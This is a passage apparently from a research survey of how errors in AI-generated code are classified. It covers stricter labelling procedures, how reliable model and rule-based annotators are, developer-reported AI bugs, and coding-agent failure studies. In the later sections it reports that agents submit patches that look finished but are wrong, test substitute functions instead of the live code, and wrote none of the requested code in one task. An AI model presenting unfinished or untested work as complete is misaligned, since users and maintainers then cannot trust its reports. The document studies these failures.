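Automatic rules can mistake server errors for errors in the model's code. An early version of AutoGEEval treated an internal server error that persisted after three retries as a sign of faulty logic, such as a badly written loop. The published version of *AutoGEEval* instead attributes these errors to limits and timeouts on Google's servers. The error code alone doesn't identify the cause, since a very demanding calculation might also make a server fail. Running the reference code at the same moment would help, because if that fails too, the server is probably at fault. These errors made up at most 0.6% of any model's failures,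 so reclassifying them hardly affects the totals.

Timeouts are similarly ambiguous. The published rules attribute them mostly to faulty logic but also mention large datasets, and a correct program can be slow.

### A stricter procedure

Many of these problems come from using a single error message to identify several kinds of error. An evaluation program could instead check for each kind separately. The following procedure is an illustration for Python, not an existing tool.

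1. Parse the code. If this fails, record a syntax error.
2. Resolve the names. Check that every variable, function and imported component exists, and record missing imports separately from invented functions.
3. Check the types. Run a type checker and record any value of the wrong type.
4. Match the arguments. Compare each call with the function's signature, which is its list of accepted parameters, and record missing, surplus or misnamed arguments.
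5. Execute the code with a time limit and record any exception, along with its full message.
6. Check the output's type against the type that the task requires.
7. Compare the output's value with the expected answer.
8. Repair the error with the smallest change that removes it, and run the program again from step 1.

Steps 2 to 4 should all run even if one of them finds an error, because a program can contain several.

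The table shows the result of applying the procedure to the five faulty versions of `mean_top3` from the opening section. For comparison, it also includes the categories from *How Many Tries Does It Take?* and from GeoJSEval, whose rules are for JavaScript but mostly carry over to Python.

| Fault | *How Many Tries Does It Take?* | GeoJSEval's rules | Stricter procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| missing bracket | syntax | syntax | step 1: syntax error |
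| `descending=True` | type or value | attribute or parameter | step 4: parameter misuse |
| `/ "3"` | type or value | attribute or parameter | step 3: type mismatch |
| `sorted(xs)[:3]` | logic | invalid answer | step 7: semantic deviation |
| `sorted(xs, reverse=False)[:3]` | logic | invalid answer | step 7: semantic deviation; step 8: caused by parameter misuse |

The second and third programs both raise a TypeError. One set of rules classifies both as type or value problems and the other as parameter problems, so a reader comparing the two studies would see a difference that comes only from the category names. The stricter procedure separates the two programs before running either.

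To catch `descending=True`, the procedure can use Python's `inspect` module, which gives the signature of `sorted` as `(iterable, /, *, key=None, reverse=False)`, with no `descending` parameter. To catch `/ "3"`, the type checker needs a declaration that the list contains numbers. The function has no type annotations, and mypy, a widely used type checker, skips such functions by default. The procedure therefore has to add an annotation such as `xs: list[int]`, which it can infer from the test's input.

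If one line contains both mistakes, steps 3 and 4 record both.

Step 6 can catch an error that the test misses. Suppose a program divides with `//`, which rounds down to a whole number, instead of `/`. For the test list `[4, 9, 1, 7, 5]`, it returns 7 instead of 7.0. In Python, 7 equals 7.0, so the test passes even though the type is wrong. On `[4, 9, 1, 7, 6]`, the same program returns 7 when the answer is about 7.33. However, a strict type check would also reject a program that correctly returned 7 as a whole number, if the task allowed that.

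### Repairing and running again

Repair is the hardest step to automate, but it is the only one that can reveal errors masked by a parse failure. *PyMETA* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repair can add. It uses 48,646 Python programs that 579 students submitted for 153 exercises. Each program's standard label comes from its first failure in parsing, execution or tests, checked in that order.

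For 97 of the programs, experts fixed one error at a time and reran the program until no error messages appeared. If the program still failed its tests, they also recorded a logic error. They found 187 errors, or 1.93 per program, where the standard method would have given 97 labels.

The 97 programs were hard for an automatic classifier to sort, so the average program probably contains fewer errors than these do. Of the 25,439 failing student submissions in the full collection, 28% stopped at a syntax, indentation or tab error, a higher share than most studies find for models writing Python. The parser therefore probably hides more errors in students' code than in models' code.

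The experts' results also changed the assessment of the classifier. In a sample of 40 programs where its answer differed from the standard label, scoring by the first error had marked every answer as wrong, but half of them matched an error that the experts found during repair.

The errors that the procedure finds after a repair depend on how it made the repair. In `mean_top3`, adding the missing bracket at the end of the line leads to a TypeError, as the opening section showed, while adding it before the division makes the program correct. If the procedure added the bracket at the end of the line, it would record a type mismatch that the model never made. It should therefore try both positions and keep the one that passes the tests.

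Changing the slice from `[:3]` to `[-3:]` would fix either of the last two programs in the table, so they need a rule for choosing between repairs. One possible rule is to choose the repair that changes the fewest words, numbers and symbols. In `sorted(xs, reverse=False)[:3]`, replacing `False` with `True` takes one change and fixing the slice takes two, so the cause is the parameter. In `sorted(xs)[:3]`, adding `, reverse=True` takes four changes and fixing the slice still takes two, so the cause is the selection.

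That rule is somewhat arbitrary. If it counted characters instead, fixing the slice would take two changes and turning `False` into `True` would take four, so it would assign both programs the same cause. A study could count either way, as long as it states the rule and applies it to every program. It should also publish the symptom next to the cause, so that readers who prefer another rule can regroup the results.

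The checks before execution also have limits. A type checker can't detect that a satellite image has no band named `B99`, because the name is a valid string and the list of bands is only on Earth Engine's server. Argument names can't be checked against a signature if the function accepts any keyword argument, or if `inspect` can't read its signature, as with the built-in `max` in Python 3.13. Type checkers also sometimes report errors in code that works. The procedure should therefore count a reported error only if the program fails and fixing the error changes what happens when it runs.

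## How reliable are automatic error labels?

Every automatic method puts some errors in the wrong category. Researchers estimate how many by labeling a sample of failures by hand and comparing those labels with the automatic ones.

### Precision, recall and exact match

In an invented example, people read 100 failed programs and find a type mismatch in 20 of them. A classifier (any program that assigns error categories) labels 25 of the 100 as type mismatches, 18 of them correctly.

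Precision is the fraction of the classifier's labels that are correct, here 18 / 25 = 72%. Recall is the fraction of the real cases that the classifier finds, here 18 / 20 = 90%. Neither means much alone. For example, a classifier that labeled every program a type mismatch would have 100% recall but 20% precision.

Exact-match accuracy is the fraction of programs for which the classifier's labels match the human labels in every category. If a program has an undeclared variable and a type error, and the classifier reports only the type error, the program counts as misclassified.

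A classifier's overall accuracy mostly reflects the common categories, and the classifier can do much worse on others. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorts reported security incidents involving language models, with precision ranging from 93% in the best category to 13% in the worst.

### What fixed rules miss

Rules based on exception names or compiler messages give the same label every time and take very little compute. When Python reports a SyntaxError, the label is rarely in dispute. But these rules identify only the symptom. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026), a test of code for industrial controllers, sorted 146 compilation failures by the compiler's first message and presented the resulting categories as symptoms, not root causes.

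An automatic label can differ greatly from the actual cause of a failure. *RoadmapBench* (2026) asks coding agents to add the features of a later release to an existing project. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to write seven decorators, which are functions that attach behaviour to other code. All seven sets of tests failed with a "not a function" TypeError. Fixed rules would label this a type error or a call to a non-existent function. But the agent had spent its 249 steps moving files between directories and had written none of the decorators.

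In another task, GPT-5.4's code raised an AttributeError with the message that the package `falcon` had no attribute `routing`. The rules in *AutoGEEval* would classify this as a parameter error. But `routing` did exist, and an import line in one of the package's own files had tried to access it before Python finished loading `falcon`. That one line stopped the tests for all five parts of the task, so a rule that counts failed parts would record five errors.

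Rule-based labelling also needs a default category for messages that match no rule. *XREPOTEST* uses its syntax category as the default for compilation failures, so a type error with unfamiliar wording would presumably be labelled a syntax error.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) directly compares rules and language models on a related task, sorting software changes by purpose, such as fixing a defect or adding a feature. Rules that looked for keywords in the description of each change reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.38 against 618 human labels. Three language models reached 0.69 to 0.71, about the same as the 0.68 between two people.

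Most of the keyword rules' mistakes were changes wrongly labeled as defect fixes, because the rules applied that label whenever a change's description suggested a fix. One description began "fix: update PHP SDK code style", but the change only altered the code's layout. The choice of classifier also affected the conclusions. The keyword rules' labels indicated that developers changed code from the AI agent Devin for different reasons than they changed human code, but none of the language models' labels showed this difference.

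These rules were simple, and Rahman and colleagues note that another team's rules reached 0.94 on 100 changes. Exceptions are also a clearer signal than the wording of a description, so rules for crashes should do better, at least at labeling symptoms.

### Checking a classifier against 600 failures

The results of *Unreliable in Practice?* depend on how well a language model sorted 86,726 failures. To check this, the researchers randomly drew 75 compilation errors and 75 runtime errors from each of the four languages. Two experts separately labelled all 600, using the code, the error message and, for a crash, the input that triggered it. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels.

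Before that discussion, the experts' labels for compilation errors had a Jaccard index of about 0.8. Most of the differences came from a few recurring errors that they interpreted differently. For runtime errors, the kappa of about 0.62 means they agreed on about 72% of the crashes, if each category was about as common in their labels as in the full results.

The table shows how often each candidate model exactly matched the final labels.

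| | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compilation errors:** GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 91% | 84% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 88% | 59% | 79% |
| **Runtime errors:** GPT-4.1-mini | 81% | 91% | 83% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71% | 80% | 53% | 72% |

The researchers chose GPT-4.1-mini. Asking it to reason step by step before answering raised accuracy by at most one percentage point in any column, and lowered it from 91% to 81% on Rust compilation errors. Each figure comes from 75 programs, so the true accuracy behind a measured 81% could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 89%.

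GPT-4.1-mini therefore matched the final crash labels more often than the experts seem to have matched each other at first. This suggests that some of its "mistakes" were debatable cases. It doesn't show that the model was better than an expert, since the final labels came from a discussion between two experts.

GPT-4.1-mini also wrote some of the programs it labelled. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), models can behave differently when they review their own output. Separate labelling accuracy figures for each model's programs would show whether that happened here.

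The classifier did well on type mismatches, with a recall of 89% to 96% and a precision of 87% to 100%, depending on the language. It did at least as well on missing imports.

Crashes were harder to label, partly because of segmentation faults. A C or C++ program usually reports a segmentation fault when it accesses memory it isn't allowed to use, but the message doesn't identify the cause, which can be an index past the end of an array, endless recursion or an array too large for the available memory. With little other information, GPT-4.1-mini tended to answer "out of bounds", and it found only 69% of the recursion errors in C++. Its out-of-bounds labels were right 78% of the time in C++ and 93% of the time in Java, where the exception identifies the error.

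### Correcting a count

Researchers who know a classifier's precision and recall can estimate how many errors it should have counted. The following table applies the published rates for out-of-bounds errors in C++ to the 75 labelled crashes.

| | Experts: out of bounds | Experts: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: out of bounds | 32 | 9 | 41 |
| Classifier: something else | 1 | 33 | 34 |
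| Total | 33 | 42 | 75 |

This confusion table shows how often the classifier mistook one category for another. Precision is 32 / 41 = 78%, and recall is 32 / 33 = 97%.

In the full results for the plain prompt, the classifier labelled 970 of 1,616 C++ crashes as out of bounds, or 60%. If 78% of those labels are right, about 757 are real out-of-bounds errors. The classifier finds only 97% of the real ones, so the total should be 757 / 0.97, or about 780. As a formula:

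true count ≈ observed count × precision / recall

The corrected share is 780 / 1,616, or about 48%. The 32 correct labels cancel out, so precision divided by recall is 33 / 41, the number of real cases in the sample divided by the number the classifier reported.

The correction is uncertain because the sample has only 33 real cases and the correction depends on ten disagreements. A standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 41% to 57%. Out-of-bounds errors remain the largest category in C++ at either end of that range.

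The researchers applied this correction to every category and report that it changed none of their overall trends. The published rates support this for type mismatches, where the count rises from 5,616 to about 5,730 for Rust and from 1,358 to about 1,430 for C++. Labelling errors therefore do not explain the gap between the languages described earlier.

Correcting the counts does change the order of Rust's runtime errors, though, moving out-of-bounds errors from second place to third. Precision for out-of-bounds errors was only 64%, so their count falls from 1,603 to about 1,030. Recall for wrong assumptions about the input was 68%, so that count rises from 1,264 to about 1,770. The labelled sample is small here too, with 14 out-of-bounds errors and 28 input errors.

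Some of the crashes probably moved from one category to the other. If a Rust program expects two numbers on a line and finds one, reading the second raises an out-of-bounds error. The root cause is the wrong guess about the input, and the bad index is a symptom of it. A language model can in principle tell them apart, but it may still label the crash based on the error message.

The formula also assumes that the full collection has the same mix of errors as the sample. Precision falls when a category is rare, because there are more programs of other kinds to mislabel. A correction for one language can therefore go wrong if someone applies it to a single model whose mix is different. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language models that grade or label, avoids this problem:

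true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the fraction of the other errors that the classifier keeps out of the category, here 33 / 42 = 79%. For C++ this gives an estimated true share of about 51% instead of 48%. The two estimates differ because the classifier labelled 60% of all crashes as out of bounds but only 55% of those in the sample.

No correction works for a category that the classifier never reports. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model meant to flag faulty conversations flagged none in one dataset, and an observed share of zero cannot be scaled up. A similar problem occurs in the C++ sample, where the classifier missed the only crash in the "Other" category, so the formula divides zero by zero.

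### Where language models go wrong as annotators

Newer models do much better as annotators than GPT-4 did with Dou and colleagues' bugs in 2024, although the tasks and categories differ.

For *RoadmapBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 3,603 failures for about $350, using the test output, the task and sometimes the agent's code. A manual check of 50 labels found 88% agreement. The paper reports this as agreement on broad categories, but it attributes most disagreements to confusion between two subtypes of the same category. Those would not count as disagreements on broad categories, so the 88% may refer to subtypes. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), GPT-5.4 separately labelled the symptom and cause of 16,118 conflicts between programmers and coding agents. It matched the human reference labels 82% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 78% of the time.

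In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied how models use library functions that are new to them, and sorted each failure into one of six categories. Rules handled syntax errors, names that Python couldn't find and programs that never called the required function. GPT-5-mini sorted the rest, using the code, the exception and the last 500 characters of the error report.

This lets the framework separate errors that raise the same exception. In one program, the model passed the argument `axis` to a SciPy function that doesn't accept it. In another, it used a set to select columns from a pandas table, which pandas doesn't allow. Both raised a TypeError, but the framework classed the first as wrong parameters and the second as wrong logic. This report's definitions would make the second a type mismatch, so even a good classifier's results can be compared with those from another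 taxonomy only as far as the categories match.

The classifier agreed with each of two annotators on about 84% of the six-way labels, while the annotators agreed with each other on 90%. It was weakest on errors in the shape or data type of an input, with a precision of 65% and a recall of 79%. Those rates imply that it overcounted such errors by about a fifth, mostly by including errors that people labeled as logic errors.

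Models, like rules, have trouble with programs that have several faults. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), GPT-4.1 classified 26 of 32 failures correctly, and its mistakes were typically in cases with more than one kind of failure. It was right in 19 of the 21 cases where it reported high confidence and in 7 of the other 11. *Why Stop at One Error?* (2025) tested models on data-science code and found that when a program had several bugs, even the best models identified the lines responsible only about 20% of the time. Those models, which included DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

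Semantic deviation is the hardest category to label, and the figures above provide little evidence about it, partly because *Unreliable in Practice?* left out wrong answers. *DevBench* (2026) used a model to score code completions without running them, and examined 50 cases where the model's score differed from people's. In 31 cases the model's score was too high, and 19 of those 31 completions looked plausible but had a small logical fault, such as an off-by-one limit. A classifier that only reads code would probably miss the same faults.

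Automatic labelers can find too many errors or too few, depending on the task. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), models given a list of error codes assigned more errors than human experts did. In *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026), models that sorted bug reports were wrong in 24.3% of 7,704 cases. Two kinds of confusion made up about 58% of these mistakes, and the more common was labeling a bug that came from outside the project's own code as not a bug.

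Mistakes that follow a pattern don't average out as the sample grows, and adding more models helps less than one might expect. Rahman and colleagues' three models agreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.84) more than any of them agreed with people. When all three gave the same label, it matched the human one 86% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 54% of the time. Looking for disagreement between models is therefore an easy way to find cases that need a person, though labels the models agree on can still be wrong. The near-perfect agreement between the two models that labelled failures for *CangjieBench* (2026) is more convincing because both also reproduced almost all of 788 manual labels.

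### What a study should report

The written rule for each category matters most, including where borderline cases go. *RoadmapBench*'s "Syntax Error" subtype includes type mismatches and unresolved names, but a reader who saw only the label would think it meant grammar errors. A study that uses a language model to label errors should also publish the prompt and exact model version, since a later version may label the same failures differently.

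Studies should also state how many labels a program can have. The annotators for *ClassEval-Pro* (2026) could give several labels to each of 500 failures, but the published totals count only the most direct root cause of each failure. Publishing both sets of totals would let readers compare the results with studies that count every error and with those that count one per program.

Agreement is most useful when measured before the annotators discuss their differences and reported both as a percentage and as kappa. Kappa can be low because one category dominates. In the earlier example, 90% agreement gave a kappa of 0.69 when each annotator called 80% of the failures semantic. If each had called 90% of them semantic, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.44. For this reason, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports only percentages, which don't correct for chance agreement.

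A confusion table should contain raw counts, because a precision of 78% from 41 labels is much weaker evidence than the same figure from 4,000. A study that compares models or languages needs a table for each. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes using the table to find pairs of categories that the classifier often confuses, then reading five to ten examples of each confusion and checking them against the written rule. If the rule supports the human label, the classifier was wrong. If it supports the classifier's label, or if people labelled similar cases differently, the fault is in the human labels. Catch-all categories such as "Other" need particular attention, because they are often defined only by what they exclude.

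A study should report how many programs it generated, how many failed and how many labels it assigned, so that readers can work out error rates as well as shares. Readers can also divide the labels by the failures to see whether the study counted one error per program or several.

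## Do the same errors appear in real software projects?

Most of the figures so far come from benchmarks, where researchers choose the tasks, know the right answer and keep every failed program. Ordinary software projects have no such record, so an error leaves a public trace only if a developer notices it, attributes it to a model and writes that down.

### What developers blame on AI

For *AI-Generated Code Issues*, published in November 2026, Rosalia Tufano and seven colleagues searched public GitHub activity from January 2022 to October 2025. They looked for commits (saved changes to a project) in which developers blamed an AI tool for a fault, with messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". Of the 914 matches, 485 were about something else, such as a bug the AI had found. Another 199 were duplicates or no longer accessible, which left 230 confirmed fixes.

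They also gathered 6,491 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared through links on GitHub. A script kept 299 that contained both code and an apology from the model, such as "You're right!" At least two people read each of the 1,863 exchanges in these conversations and confirmed a coding mistake in 453. Finally, they interviewed 17 practitioners and three researchers who use AI coding tools, and marked 185 passages about faults.

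The resulting list has 87 types of issue in eight broad groups. Functional correctness is the largest group, with 38.8% of the cases. Errors that a compiler or similar check would report make up about 25% (24.8% in the paper's figure and 25.2% in its text), and code that is hard to read or maintain makes up 11.8%. The other groups cover configuration, user interfaces, performance, testing and documentation.

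The table gives the counts for the types closest to the four main categories. One case can have several labels.

| Type of issue | Commits | Chat exchanges | Interviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax and types, all | 36 | 42 | 8 | 86 |
| of which: broken statements, brackets, indentation or quoting | 28 | 28 | 1 | 57 |
| of which: type errors | 7 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| Function or attribute that doesn't exist | 15 | 47 | 6 | 68 |
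| Wrong API | 8 | 23 | 5 | 36 |
| Wrong parameters | 16 | 12 | 4 | 32 |
| Incorrect algorithm | 7 | 54 | 10 | 71 |
| Missing edge case | 13 | 25 | 6 | 44 |
| Incorrect condition | 11 | 4 | 0 | 15 |

The published percentages imply a total of roughly 810 cases. Syntax errors make up about 7% of these, a small share, as in most Python benchmarks. Type errors make up 2% to 3%. Invented functions, wrong APIs and wrong parameters, which all count as API misuse under the definitions used here, add up to 136 cases, or about 17%.

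Some of these errors also fit the earlier finding that models make more syntax errors in unfamiliar notation. In one commit, a developer fixed code that Gemini had written for CUDA, an extension of C++ for graphics processors. The model had written `__global` where CUDA requires `__global__`.

The counts for individual types are less certain than those for the broad groups. When two coders labelled the same commit, they chose identical labels in 40% of cases and agreed on the broad group in 65%. Two more people reviewed each disagreement, but the gap between 36 wrong APIs and 32 wrong parameters is still too small to mean anything. Wang and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.91, but they were applying a finished codebook with 13 root causes, while Tufano and colleagues were choosing among dozens of labels and still adding new ones.

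### What the older taxonomies leave out

Tufano and colleagues compared their error taxonomy with five earlier ones, including those by Tambon, Wang, Dou and their respective colleagues. Each earlier taxonomy covers 19% to 30% of their categories, and 50 of their 87 specific error types appear in none of the five.

Much of that gap comes from scope. Only 41 of the 87 types belong to functional correctness or to build errors, so a study that sorts failed tests of short functions could cover about half the list at most. Short functions have no configuration files, web pages or documentation in which errors could occur. The comparison also favours detailed schemes, because an older label such as "Compilation and Runtime Errors" counts as a match for a broad group but for none of the types inside it.

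Some of the new types concern the code itself, and benchmarks rarely produce them. In one commit, Copilot updated a script to download version 3.5.2 of the OpenSSL library instead of 3.5.1, but replaced the checksum, a string the script uses to verify the download, with an invalid one. The script would have fetched the right file and then rejected it. A type checker would not catch the error, because any string is allowed there, and a model could not find the right value in the project's code.

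### Which mistakes leave a trace

Incorrect algorithms appear 54 times in the conversations but only 7 times in the commits. Tufano and colleagues attribute the difference to developers rarely committing code whose overall logic is visibly wrong. A developer who sees such code in a chat complains and asks for another version.

Smaller errors are more likely to reach commits. Wrong conditions appear in 11 commits and 4 exchanges, and wrong parameters in 16 commits and 12 exchanges, although the sample of exchanges is twice as large. Grammar errors are also more common in commits, at about 12% versus 6% of exchanges. This is surprising, since a file that can't be parsed fails at once. An obvious mistake may be easier to blame on a tool, or brackets may go missing when an editor inserts a suggestion into existing code.

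Both sources miss mistakes that nobody notices, such as a function returning a plausible but wrong number, because these prompt neither a complaint nor a repair. They also miss faults that developers fix without mentioning the tool.

The researchers labelled each exchange separately, rather than each conversation as a whole, so an error that the model fails to fix can be counted several times. This probably inflates the figures for invented functions and wrong algorithms. In one example in the paper, the model called a method that didn't exist, proposed several replacements that also failed, and eventually returned to a version with the original error.

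To check their filters, the researchers read 30 conversations that had been too long for the sample and 30 without an apology. The long ones contained 128 further issues, while only two of those without an apology contained any. Every issue fitted an existing type. This suggests the list is nearly complete for ChatGPT conversations, but the check doesn't show whether the proportions are right.

In the interviews, 19 of the 20 participants mentioned subtle bugs in syntactically valid code, and 16 mentioned requested features that the tool had left out. These are impressions, and people probably remember best the bugs that took them the most time.

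The researchers also recorded the cause of an issue where it was clear, in 186 cases. They traced 70 of these (38%) to the prompt, including 43 to incomplete requirements and 24 to ambiguity. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark study, unclear descriptions explained only 1.9% of programs with hallucinations. The two percentages measure different things, but a large difference is plausible because benchmark designers try to specify each task fully, whereas a developer in a chat may start with one sentence and add the rest later.

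### Searching repositories for model-written bugs

Commit messages can reveal errors in model-written code only when developers disclose that a model wrote it. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to identify model-written code from the code itself. They used DetectCodeGPT, which inserts spaces and line breaks into a file and measures how much this lowers the file's probability under a language model. The drop tends to be larger for model-written code than for human-written code.

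They applied it to confirmed bugs in open-source projects. It flagged 10.79% of the bugs from the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of security flaws, and 5.56% of those from OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for bugs in open-source software. The flagged bugs included failures to verify a user's identity, unchecked list positions and uncaught exceptions.

These percentages are weak evidence of how many bugs models cause. When the researchers ran the detector on eight well-known repositories, it flagged 82.16% of the code in Google's go-github as it stood in October 2021, when AI coding tools had barely appeared. By 2025 the figure had fallen to 69.62%. The detector seems to flag repetitive code, such as tests, whoever wrote it. Lowering its threshold by 20% made it flag more than 90% of the code in every repository. It also judged whole files, so a person could have written the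 bug in a flagged file.

Ji and colleagues call their results indirect evidence and list most of these problems. They suggest that developers may remove bugs from generated code before committing it. That would fit the findings on algorithm errors, but a detector with so many false alarms can't confirm it. The bug collections also contain mostly security flaws and crashes, so they couldn't show how often models make other kinds of mistakes.

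Authorship is clearer when an AI agent submits a change under its own name, as a pull request that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) found that maintainers had rejected 46.41% of the fixes proposed by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,000 pull requests from five agents and found that changes to documentation and build settings fared best, while bug fixes and performance improvements fared worst.

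A rejection doesn't always mean that the code has an error, though. A maintainer may turn down a correct fix because someone else has already made one or because the problem isn't a priority. Abujadallah and colleagues recommend choosing tasks better, so that agents don't work on fixes that nobody wants.

### Analysing generated Java without running it

Static analysis examines code without running it and can find faults that developers and tests have missed. Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, used SonarQube, a static analysis tool with about 550 default rules for Java, to check solutions that five models wrote for 4,442 tasks. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and OpenCoder-8B.

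All three researchers work for Sonar, which makes SonarQube, and they conclude that static analysis is an important safeguard. Sonar has an interest in that conclusion, although anyone with the same code and rules could repeat the counts.

Between 90% and 93% of the issues were code smells, patterns that make code harder to maintain without making it wrong. Bugs made up 5% to 8% and security vulnerabilities about 2%. The table shows the range across the five models for some kinds of bug.

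| Kind of bug | Share of each model's bugs |
|---|---|
| Control flow, such as faulty conditions and loops | 15–48% |
| Exception handling | 12–17% |
| Breaking the rules for using an API | 9–19% |
| Files or connections left open | 7–15% |
| Unsafe type conversions | 7–13% |
| Missing values | 6–9% |

SonarQube finds some mistakes that unit tests usually miss. It flagged 54 unclosed resources in Claude Sonnet 4's code and 50 in Llama's, the same kind of misuse as the unclosed file in the earlier list of faulty calls. Unlike most type mismatches in the compilation studies, the unsafe conversions are accepted by the Java compiler and fail only if a value has another type when the program runs.

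SonarQube has no information about the task, so it can't detect a function that returns the three smallest numbers instead of the three largest. The study therefore can't show how common semantic deviation is. It also provides little evidence about syntax errors, because the prompt asked for compilable code and SonarQube mainly checks code that parses.

Sabra and colleagues conclude that code can pass its tests and still have hidden defects. This is surely true, but their figure of 2.11 issues per passing task for Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't measure it. The figure equals all 7,225 issues, including those in failed programs, divided by 77.04% of the 4,442 tasks. That pass rate comes from Java versions of HumanEval and MBPP, which can supply only a small part of the tasks, and the researchers didn't test the rest.

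### Agents that compile and test their own code

Most earlier studies examined programs as the model first wrote them. A coding agent can compile, test and revise its code before submitting it, which should remove errors that produce an error message and leave those that don't.

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether recent models make the same errors in real projects. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks built from 34 repositories. Twelve models each attempted the tasks in the same agent program, Claude Code. They received the requirements in stages, with up to two reports of failed requirements at each stage. The models completed 469 of the 732 runs, and the researchers labelled each of the 263 failures with the earliest mistake that explained it.

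| Main cause of failure | All 12 models | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Hy3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong behaviour or API details | 70 (26.6%) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Build, type or runtime failure | 69 (26.2%) | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| Working code that the user's command or page never reaches | 57 (21.7%) | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| Parts of the program disagree about shared data | 39 (14.8%) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Anything else | 28 (10.6%) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
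| All failures | 263 | 17 | 18 | 39 |

Errors that produce a message remain at the end of a run more often than one might expect, but how often depends heavily on the model. GPT-6 Astra, which completed the most tasks, ended 3 of its 61 runs (about 5%) with a broken build or a crash. Hy3, the weakest model, did so in 17 runs (28%).

The build category combines everything that stops the program from compiling, starting or running, so syntax errors can't be counted separately. The examples suggest that few failures were simple slips. GLM 5.3 Flash, for instance, changed only part of a data structure, guessed the parameters of some functions and left the resulting compiler errors unresolved. These failures also hide others, since nothing else can work if the program doesn't run. In 65 of the 69 cases, the final program met none of the requirements.

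Type mismatches appear in more than one row. While revising its second stage of a chat application, Grok 4.6 introduced the error "message.content is not iterable", which means the code tried to loop over a value that isn't a list or similar. The model kept adding features for four more stages without fixing the error and finished with one of six requirements met. On another task, GPT-6 Astra treated a worker object as a process identifier. This is also a type mismatch on the definitions used here, but Feng and colleagues class it as wrong behaviour because it didn't break the build. GPT-6 Astra received two reports of the failure and didn't fix it, although eight of the other eleven models completed the task.

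Agents can avoid most build errors even without a compiler. *BC-Bench* (Sun and Hansen, 2026) tested GitHub Copilot with Claude Opus 4.6 on 101 bugs in Microsoft's business software. The code is in AL, a specialised language. A GitHub search found only 338 AL repositories under a common open-source licence, compared with about 2.4 million for Python. The agent could read and edit the code but not compile it. It made five attempts at each bug and failed in 176 of the 505 attempts.

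Only 10 of those failures (5.7%) were patches that didn't build. In 84 (47.7%) the agent changed none of the lines that the human fix had changed, and in 78 (44.3%) it found the right place but made the wrong repair. In the other four, the agent ran out of time. Sun and Hansen classified the 78 wrong repairs by hand and found 36 incomplete fixes, 34 with wrong business logic and 8 that misused AL or its APIs.

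This differs greatly from Gleam and Cangjie, where most failures were syntactic. The agent in *BC-Bench* had a big advantage because it could imitate the millions of lines of AL in the project it was editing, and half of the human fixes changed nine lines or fewer. The result suggests that existing code can partly replace both training data and a compiler, at least for small changes.

### Wrong fixes that look finished

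Much of the research on agents uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects. The agent receives the problem report and the code, and hidden tests check its patch. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes an agent, built on a model with downloadable weights, that left 126 problems unsolved. For 115 of them (91.3%), the patch applied cleanly but failed the hidden tests. The study classes these as semantic errors, but this category would also include a patch that crashes with a TypeError, so 91.3% is an upper limit on the share of unsolved problems that involve semantic deviation.

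Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models on 50 of these problems, five times each, to separate bad luck from consistent misunderstanding. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time but solved the problem in only 44% of runs. On 19 problems, all five of its patches failed. Mehta calls this pattern "silent semantic failure", and it accounts for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs. The share was 80% for Llama 4, 40% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave up more often instead of submitting a patch.

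The five wrong patches for a problem were much more alike than patches for different problems. Some similarity is inevitable because all five edit the same part of the project, but the result is consistent with the model misreading the problem in the same way each time. *BC-Bench* provides more direct evidence, since its agent produced exactly the same wrong patch in all five attempts on two of the bugs.

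Running tests helps less if the agent writes them with the same misunderstanding that led to the faulty code. When Mehta told GPT-5 to write a failing test before changing any code, its success rate went from 44.4% to 44.0%. In FeatureLoop, the agent had skipped the relevant check or tested a substitute in 198 of the 263 failures (75.3%). One model tested an internal function for merging data, which worked, but the live service still used the old code.

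Agents can also break parts of a project that their own tests don't cover. In *TensorBench* (2026), which asks agents to extend a framework for numerical computing, 44.1% to 65.4% of failures, depending on the agent, involved breaking a test that had passed before. OpenAI's Codex 5.5 had 19 failures in which all of its own new tests passed but an older one didn't.

Independent agents can also make the same mistake. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) had different agents write the same program in several languages and ran the results on a million random tests. Many versions failed on the same two conditions, which depend on the smallest circle that encloses three points. The agents had instead computed the circle that passes through all three.

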